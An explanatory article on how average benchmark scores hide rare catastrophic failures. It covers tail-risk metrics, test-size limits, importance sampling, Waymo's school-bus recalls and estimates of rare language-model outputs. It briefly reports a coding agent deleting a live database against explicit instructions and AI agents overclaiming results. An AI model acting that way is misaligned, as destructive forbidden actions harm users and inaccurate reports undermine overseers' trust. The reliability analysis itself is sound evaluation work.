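# Why average scores hide rare catastrophic failures and gradual internal decline in AI systems

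## What does an average score keep, and what does it discard?

An aggregate metric is a single number that summarises many results. In artificial intelligence it is usually an average. Developers run a system on a set of test problems, score each answer and report the mean. Researchers rank systems by such numbers, and companies quote them when they release a new model. Averages are easy to compute and compare, but they don't show how bad the worst result was, or where or when the failures occurred. This omission hardly matters for a spelling checker, but it matters a great deal for a system capable of catastrophic failure, meaning a single failure whose harm outweighs the benefit of a very large number of successes.

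Such failures are easier to picture with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by running code or issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They point out that accuracy figures give an error like that the same weight as a formatting mistake.

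### Error, accuracy, reward and return

The simplest way to score a system is to mark each answer right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of right answers and the error rate is the share of wrong ones. A model that correctly answers 830 of the 1,000 questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) has an accuracy of 83%. When the answers are quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, error means the distance between the prediction and the true value.

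Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has its own vocabulary. At each step the system takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. One complete run, such as a single game, is an episode. The return is the total reward in an episode, and designers often discount the later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

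Behind the average of any of these measures stands an expected value. To find it, multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products:

E[X] = Σ x · P(X = x)

Accuracy is the average of a score X that equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average on a test estimates the expected value of X. Multiplying the test average by the number of cases gives the exact total score, so an average keeps the total but discards how it was spread over the cases.

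### Four kinds of averaging

Evaluators average over test cases, repeated attempts, time and the components of a combined score, often over several of these at once.

Averaging over test cases is the most familiar kind, but the resulting score can mean two things. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both measures are averages over cases, so neither identifies the cases that fail.

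Language models are partly random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. NIST gives an example from two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" requires models to judge whether an argument is valid. On "Penguins in a Table", the models' results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more between questions. On "Formal Fallacies", results varied more across attempts at the same question and less between questions.

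Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and never solves the remaining 30, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each task. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers at Princeton University, observes that targeted mitigation is possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable. An operator can send the first agent's 30 known problem tasks to a human, but can't tell in advance which of the second agent's tasks to send, because any of them may fail.

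An average also discards the order of results over time. If a system's monthly accuracy falls by one point a month, from 99% in January to 88% in December, its average for the year is 93.5%. A system that stayed at 93.5% throughout has the same average, and so does one that climbed from 88% to 99%. Similarly, an episode with rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same total return, 8, as one with rewards of 10, 10, 10 and −22. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the episode that ends in disaster scores higher, with a return of 11.1 compared with 6.9 for the steady one. Many benchmark scores come from a single date and contain no information about change over time, which is one reason why Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests after deployment.

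Combined scores average over components that may have little to do with one another. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) discusses the benchmarks MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and BIG-bench, which has 204 tasks. A mean over MMLU's subjects hides how much a model's performance varies between them, and it weights the subjects differently than a given product's users would. The paper proposes publishing a low-end figure next to the mean, such as the score at the 10th percentile of subjects, and reporting tests of truthfulness separately.

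*K-Bench* (2026) graded 1,602 runs by AI agents on real scientific requests. Scores for scientific accuracy were 1.11 points lower than scores for communication, so a combined mean lets good presentation make up for weaker science. Honesty and calibration had the second-highest average score of any dimension, at 7.30, yet graders tagged overclaiming more often than any other fault. The paper concludes that researchers should now study the failing runs instead of the pooled mean.

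Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise earn a respectable average. The score combines consistency across runs, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, and predictability, meaning how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

### Two systems with the same mean cost

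Severity is how much harm a failure does, as distinct from how often it happens. A small example shows what goes missing when a metric ignores it. System A fails in 2% of cases, and each failure costs 1 unit. System B fails in 1 case in 10,000, at a cost of 200 units. If a unit is ten dollars, A's failures might each waste ten dollars of a clerk's time, while B's failure sends a two-thousand-dollar refund to the wrong person. The expected costs per case are:

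- System A: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02
- System B: 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02

Over 10,000 cases, each system is expected to cost its operator 200 units, A through 200 small failures and B through one large one. Their mean costs are therefore equal, but B has the higher accuracy, 99.99% to A's 98%, even though its worst failure is 200 times as costly as A's. In practice the accuracy gap may look even wider, because a test of ordinary size will probably contain no failures by B.

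B is not necessarily the worse system. An operator that handles millions of cases and can absorb an occasional large loss has reason to be indifferent between the two. An operator has reason to avoid B if a loss of 200 would bankrupt it, or if the loss is an injury. Neither operator can make this choice from the mean alone.

Engineers had this argument long before AI benchmarks existed. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a frequent, mild one. They proposed describing risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. An analyst can use the list to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. A's curve is flat at 2% up to a damage of 1, then drops to zero. B's curve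 is flat at only 0.01% but extends to a damage of 200. The area under each curve is the mean damage, 0.02. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a single number is not enough to communicate risk, and that even one curve is not enough when the probabilities are themselves uncertain.

Most AI safety testing doesn't produce a curve. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels they use. A pass-or-fail benchmark would report only 98% for A and 99.99% for B.

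Grading severity helps only if the average preserves the differences between grades. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues report separately is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. They credit this product to Kaplan and Garrick, which is odd because Kaplan and Garrick called it misleading. If B's failure counts as 1 on a severity scale and A's as 0.005, both systems get a safety score of 0.9999. The paper's actual weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, so the most severe violation can count for only four times as much as the mildest. If A's failures rate as low and B's as high, A scores 0.995 and B 0.9999, and the system with the far worse failure is ahead again. But the paper also reports the two factors separately, and on severity alone B would score 0 and A 0.75.

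### Quantiles and conditional value-at-risk

The tail is the rare, extreme end of a distribution of outcomes. Researchers in finance have studied for decades how to summarise it, and their two standard tools apply to AI with little change.

The 99% quantile of cost, called Value-at-Risk in finance, is the smallest amount that at least 99% of cases do not exceed. Only 98% of A's cases cost nothing, so its quantile is 1. For B, 99.99% of cases cost nothing, so its quantile is 0. A measure meant for bad outcomes is therefore 0 for the system with the worse failure. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that the quantile marks where the worst cases begin and is unaffected by how serious they are beyond that point. If B's failure cost 200 million, its 99% quantile would still be 0.

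A quantile of loss can also be low for each of two risks but high for the two combined. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Kisiala, 2015) gives an example in which two investments each have a 4% chance of losing 1,000 and never lose together. The 95% quantile of loss is 0 for either one alone. An investor who holds both has an 8% chance of losing 1,000, so the quantile rises to 1,000. For the same reason, two software components that each pass a quantile test could fail it together.

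Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome across a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. Acerbi and Tasche call it expected shortfall. The worst 1% of 10,000 cases is 100 cases. A has 200 failures, so its worst 100 cases are all failures and its CVaR is 1. B's worst 100 cases are one failure with a loss of 200 and 99 cases with no loss, so its CVaR is 2.

It is easy to get this calculation wrong. A common shortcut is to average every case at or above the quantile, and this works when costs vary continuously. B's 99% quantile is 0, however, and every case costs 0 or more, so the shortcut averages all 10,000 cases and returns 0.02, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the error by holding the fraction fixed even when many cases tie at the threshold. Ties of this kind are normal in AI testing, where most cases cost nothing. Kisiala gives an equivalent formula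 that handles them:

CVaR = λ · q + (1 − λ) · m, with λ = (Ψ − α) / (1 − α)

Here α is the confidence level, q is the quantile, m is the mean of the costs strictly above q, and Ψ is the share of cases at or below q. For B at the 99% level, Ψ is 0.9999, so λ is 0.99. The result is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 200 = 2, as before.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 99.99% |
| Mean cost | 0.02 | 0.02 |
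| 99% quantile of cost | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 200 |

CVaR is the only measure in the table that can rank B as the more dangerous system, and whether it does depends on the cut. The worst 5% of cases includes every failure from both systems, so at that cut CVaR is just the mean divided by 0.05. The two systems' scores differ only when the cut is below 2%. The full difference of 200 to 1 appears at 0.01%, where B's score is based on one case in 10,000. To choose the cut well, an evaluator needs some idea of how rare the worst failures are, which is often uncertain.

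### Rare failures and hidden decline

Every statistic in the table is calculated from a list of recorded results. Some failures on that list barely change the average because they are rare or concentrated in a small group. If a system fails half the time for 1% of its users, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A finer statistic, or a separate score for the group, reveals these failures. A failure that never occurred during testing is not on the list, so the evaluator needs more test cases, or better-chosen ones, to find it.

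Internal degradation is a loss inside a system that its current score does not yet show. A neural network can lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data, while still performing its present task as well as before. A language model's answers can become less varied while each one still gets the maximum score. At that stage, a healthy copy of a system and an impaired one may have identical lists of scores, in which case their means, quantiles and CVaR are identical too.

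*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses its title phrase for any measurement that cannot distinguish a failing state from a non-failing one. The phrase covers both rare failures and internal decline, but they need different remedies. More test cases of the same kind can eventually expose a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. They will not expose a loss of plasticity, because detecting that requires giving the network something new to learn and measuring how well it learns it.

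## Why can an ordinary test set miss a rare catastrophic failure?

A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, because the chance that every case passes is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. A clean result does rule out higher failure rates, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### What a clean test rules out

Assume that each test case is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet in use, and that each draw fails with the same probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

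(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests.

If the true rate were above 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one failure appears, so an evaluator who sees a single failure in 30,000 tests can only claim a rate below about 1.6 in 10,000.

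Measuring a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. The standard error of an estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the rate itself:

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

A test set of n cases with failure rate p produces np failures on average, and the relative precision of the estimated failure rate depends on that number. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in 10,000 cases, producing 100 failures takes about a million cases.

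| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Clean tests needed to bound the rate at this level | Tests needed to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million | 100 million |

Running a million tests may be practical for a spam filter, but it is impractical for an agent whose tasks each take an hour and need an expert to grade them. Evaluators can run fewer tests by sampling failure-prone cases more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Without such a method, they would need about 11 million episodes to estimate, with 10% precision, the failure rate of a simulated humanoid robot that fails about once in 110,000 episodes.

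These figures are also optimistic, because real test sets rarely meet the two assumptions behind them. Suppose a developer builds 1,000 test questions by writing 50 templates and filling each one in 20 ways. If the 20 variants of a template always pass or fail together, the test contains only 50 independent cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 6% instead of 0.3%. The other assumption, that test cases resemble the cases in use, can fail completely. If a test set for driving software contains no school buses, adding more of the same cases provides no evidence about school buses.

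### When one failure costs more than thousands of successes earn

Take an agent that earns 1 unit for each success and loses 100,000 units for each failure, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected value of one use is:

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100,000 ≈ −9

The agent loses money on average, but a test of 1,000 cases will usually suggest the opposite.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Probability | Mean value that the test reports |
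|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 9.0% | −99 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | −199 or lower |

No single test of this size can produce a mean near −9. If a developer repeated the test many times, the means would average to −9, which is why statisticians call the sample mean unbiased. But most developers run the test once, and nine times in ten they would see +1. If they then released the agent and customers used it a million times, they should expect about 100 failures and a net loss of about 9 million units.

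The usual safeguard, an error bar, also fails here because evaluators normally calculate it from the spread of the test results. In a clean test every result is +1, so the calculated error is zero, even though the true standard error for 1,000 cases is about 32 units. The rule of three gives a more realistic range. A clean test of 1,000 cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would make the expected value about −299. The developer therefore knows only that the agent's expected value probably lies between −299 and +1.

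The same problem affects comparisons between systems. Suppose a rival agent earns 0.9 units every time and never fails. It is the better choice, but it will rank second in about 90% of tests with 1,000 cases. A company that uses such tests to choose models will tend to pick the ones whose failures are too rare to show up.

Real losses vary in size, and the same problem arises when their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^(−1.1), for every x above 1. The mean loss is 11, and more than half of that mean comes from losses above 534, which occur in one case per 1,000. About 37% of 1,000-case tests will contain no loss that large, and the average loss in those tests will be around 5, less than half the true mean. Occasionally a test will include a huge loss and have an average far above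 11, and the developer may be tempted to discard that loss as an outlier.

### Aircraft software and driverless miles

Aviation engineers met this limit when computers began to control aircraft. For a function whose failure could bring down an airliner, a common target was one failure in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could confirm this rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a test without failures would have to run three times as long, which would take about 34 years even with 10,000 copies of the software running in parallel.

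Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, simultaneous failures should be extremely rare. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and confirming that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the target failure rate directly.

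Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident an observer should be after watching a program run without failure. For an observer who begins with almost no information about the failure rate, the chance that the program will survive a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

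t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. To have the same chance for a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the code or a good record with similar products, can justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

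Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release and would also need other methods.

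Anyone who relies on a mileage total also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers change driving software many times a year, so strictly speaking, the miles driven before each change are evidence about a different system. Pooling the miles is reasonable if every release is at least as safe as the one before it, but a new release can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

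### Waymo's crash record and its school-bus recall

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, though with paying passengers instead of as a test. The crash comparison that Waymo (2026) announced in September covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, up to the end of June. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

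The second percentage comes from about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's own rate well, since the relative standard error is nearly 60%. But the gap between 3 and 58 is much too large to be luck. Showing that a system is much better than a known benchmark takes far fewer miles than measuring its failure rate precisely.

There is less data for a single city or a rarer outcome. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, a 100% reduction from the human rate of 0.22 per million miles. But at that rate, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. By the rule of three, the upper bound on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Waymo says it does not report deaths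 separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that this calculation is possible only because Waymo volunteers its mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' rates.

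While Waymo was building up this record, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Waymo reported the problem to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

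Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, about a week after the release reached most of its fleet. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of times its cars passed school buses. They installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the behaviour had led to 12 police citations but no collisions.

Because there were no collisions, the fault added nothing to Waymo's crash rate, and the crash comparison could have missed it even with unlimited data. The comparison also pools all software releases. Waymo correctly argues that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, but pooling also averages the effect of a two-month fault over years of driving.

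NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation in October 2025, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, so there were roughly 0.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate for crashes causing any injury is 0.67 per million miles, so citations for this one fault were about as frequent as injury crashes. The rate per school bus encountered must have been much higher, but the recall report doesn't give the number of encounters.

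NHTSA's investigation began with one media report, about a car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a bus and passed close to children who were getting off. Based on that case and the number of miles driven, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. This is the reverse of the rule of three, since one observed failure in a fleet of that size suggests there are others nobody has reported.

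In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, announces the recall and says in the same statement that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. A low overall crash rate is compatible with a fault in how the cars respond to school buses. Waymo also points out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians throughout, so the fault may have been less dangerous than it looked. Twelve citations without a collision can't show how often such a fault would eventually injure a child.

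The November fix removed one cause of the violations, but they continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop, so a comparison with average human behaviour might not have shown a problem either.

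In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. It also mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, but Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already cited 19 Austin incidents in an email to Waymo on 24 November 2025, a week after the company finished installing the fix. Those 19 therefore can't account for most of the later incidents.

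*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. At the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have received about 34 citations in 20 weeks of school, so zero citations is good evidence that the rate has fallen, provided that police and schools are recording violations as carefully as before. By the rule of three, zero citations is also compatible with an underlying rate of up to three over the same period.

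Two more recalls followed in 2026 for faults in other uncommon situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In the other recall, cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Most miles involve neither situation, so even a serious weakness in handling them has little effect on a rate per million miles.

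### What AI safety benchmarks record

Road regulators require companies to report crashes and how serious the injuries were. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they examined rely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is. Whether that figure holds for AI safety benchmarks in general depends on how they chose the 210.

The reviewers searched major machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues and a preprint library for papers whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and a safety-related word such as "fairness", "privacy" or "red-teaming". They then read the abstracts and kept English papers that introduced a safety benchmark. Two of the reviewers first coded 10 items separately and compared their answers to settle the definitions. The team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each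 one.

After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns of substance, and the team continued to 210 to confirm this before stopping. This method works well for finding what kinds of flaws exist, but it does not produce a random sample, so the 79% describes these 210 benchmarks and has no margin of error for the field as a whole. The definition of safety also included tests of bias and privacy, where a single catastrophic failure is often not the main concern. Still, pass-or-fail rates would remain dominant if the figure were corrected by several percentage points either way.

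Yu and colleagues also object to calling a benchmark's failure rate a probability of harm. The rate depends on which prompts the designers chose, while the risk in use depends on how often people send such prompts. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 5% of test prompts about self-harm, and one conversation in 10,000 raises the subject. The chatbot would then mishandle it in about one conversation in 200,000. In their review, Yu and colleagues combine benchmark results with estimates of how common each subject is, and find that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

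The review also suggests treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. This seems too strong because a benchmark full of hostile or sensitive prompts can have a much higher failure rate than ordinary use, as the self-harm example shows. It makes more sense to correct for how common the prompts are first, then add a safety margin for cases the benchmark leaves out.

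Test sets can leave out many of the situations in which a model might fail. The review classifies 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing only known risks with predefined triggers, and just two as looking for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The test data are fixed in advance in 89% of the benchmarks. Running a fixed benchmark 100 times produces 100 answers to each question, which may expose a model that fails occasionally on those questions. But repeating the test adds no new questions, so it won't reveal a failure that occurs only in an untested situation.

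## How can the rate of a failure too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Even a rough idea of where a system fails can be enough for an evaluator to estimate the failure rate with importance sampling, using a test of practical size rather than waiting for failures to turn up by chance.

### Importance sampling, step by step

Take an agent that issues refunds and fails once in 10,000 requests. Suppose that all its failures come from two unusual kinds of request.

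| Kind of request | Share of all requests | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in a foreign currency | 0.4% | 1% | 0.00004 |
| Customer with two accounts | 0.1% | 6% | 0.00006 |
| Everything else | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

A random test of 1,000 requests would contain about four foreign-currency refunds and one customer with two accounts, and would probably show no failures. The evaluator instead fills half the test with foreign-currency refunds and half with two-account customers. Statisticians call this artificial mix the proposal distribution, q, as opposed to the distribution p that the agent meets in use. Each case gets a weight of p divided by q:

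- Foreign currency: 0.004 / 0.5 = 0.008
- Two accounts: 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

On average, the 500 foreign-currency refunds produce 5 failures and the 500 two-account requests produce 30. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator adds up the weights of the failed cases and divides by the number of tests:

(5 × 0.008 + 30 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0001

After weighting, the 35 failures in 1,000 tests give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 3.5% unweighted. The estimate has a relative standard error of about 21%, and an ordinary random test would need roughly 230,000 requests to reach the same precision.

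Written generally, with h(x) equal to 1 if case x fails and 0 if it doesn't, the estimator is:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

It is unbiased because q cancels out of its expected value:

Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) · h(x)

The right-hand side is the true failure rate. The cancellation works only if q gives a nonzero probability to every case that can fail. If it does, the choice of q affects how much the estimates vary from one test to the next, but not their long-run average.

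The ideal proposal would draw nothing but failures, in the same proportions in which they occur in use:

q*(x) = p(x) · h(x) / μ

Here μ is the true failure rate. Every weight would equal μ, so a single draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can build this proposal, because it requires knowing μ and where every failure is. A good proposal approximates it by sampling failures often and keeping their relative frequencies about right.

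### How a gap in the proposal lowers the estimate

Now suppose the evaluator doesn't know about the problem with two-account customers and tests 1,000 foreign-currency refunds. Each has a weight of 0.004, and about 10 fail. The estimate is 10 × 0.004 / 1,000, or 0.4 failures per 10,000 requests, which is 60% below the true rate of 1. A 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7 per 10,000 would exclude the true rate. A larger test would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

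Including a few two-account customers satisfies the mathematical condition but barely helps in practice. If they make up one draw in 1,000, the test has about a 6% chance of containing a two-account failure. That failure would carry a weight of 1 and push the estimate to about 10 per 10,000, ten times the true rate. In the other 94% of tests, the estimate stays near 0.4 per 10,000, which is much too low, even though the estimates average out to the true rate.

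The results also don't show that anything was missed. Analysts often judge an importance-sampling estimate by how evenly the weights are spread, because a few huge weights make it unreliable. In the 94% of tests that miss the two-account failures, all the failed cases have nearly the same weight, so the estimate passes this check. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and point out that a sample is least likely to contain the cases that would reveal it.

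### Learning from weaker agents

In most systems nobody has a list of the request types that cause trouble. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes a way to learn one for reinforcement-learning agents. One of the test systems was the simulated humanoid mentioned earlier, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken just under 300,000 episodes. Running the finished agent for that many episodes would produce two or three falls, far too few to train a predictor of which starting positions are dangerous.

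Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, and the training records contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used the network's predictions for importance sampling.

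Their proposal allows for chance, since the same starting position may lead to a fall on one run and not on the next. They proved that the best proposal then draws each starting condition in proportion to p(x) multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If one condition is four times as likely to cause failure as another, its p(x) is therefore multiplied by twice as much. For the refund agent, this rule gives 62% foreign-currency refunds and 38% two-account customers, so the even split was close to the best choice.

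The researchers tested the method on the humanoid, which had to stay standing from a random initial posture, and on a simulated car, which had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. They evaluated five agents in each setting.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
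| Median saving in finding a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving in estimating the rate | 14 times | 34 times |

An estimate counted as successful here if it fell within a factor of three of the true rate, and the episode counts are the numbers needed to succeed 95% of the time. The reduction in episodes is much smaller for estimation than for search because a search can stop at the first weak spot, while an estimate has to account for all of them.

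Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so it could not distinguish between those 36. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked by random testing.

This method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor has to rank starting conditions by risk roughly correctly. Its risk estimates can all be ten times too high without changing the proposal distribution, because only the relative risk of different conditions matters. But suppose a driving agent learns to go fast only at the end of training. It might crash on long straights that its slower predecessors handled safely, and a predictor trained on those predecessors would direct tests away from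 straights.

The assumption held well enough in these two settings. The researchers checked their estimates against failure rates from 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Such a check is practical in a simulator but not on a public road, where the method would be most useful. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Random tests would catch failures the predictor misses if those failures were fairly common, but not if they were very rare.

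### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A language model can fail because someone sends an unusual input, or because an ordinary input occasionally produces a bad answer. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) deals with unusual inputs. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as estimating how often a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top choice for what comes next. Wu and Hilton ran about 4 billion random inputs through very small models to obtain reference values. Their importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that would trigger the token, but for the rarest tokens the methods often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

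*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both sources of failure. It starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A test that records one answer per query yields only passes and failures, and may yield no failures. Elicitation probabilities still show which queries came closest to failing and how small risks add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

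The riskiest query among 100,000 will usually be worse than the riskiest among 1,000. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

One method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a larger set.

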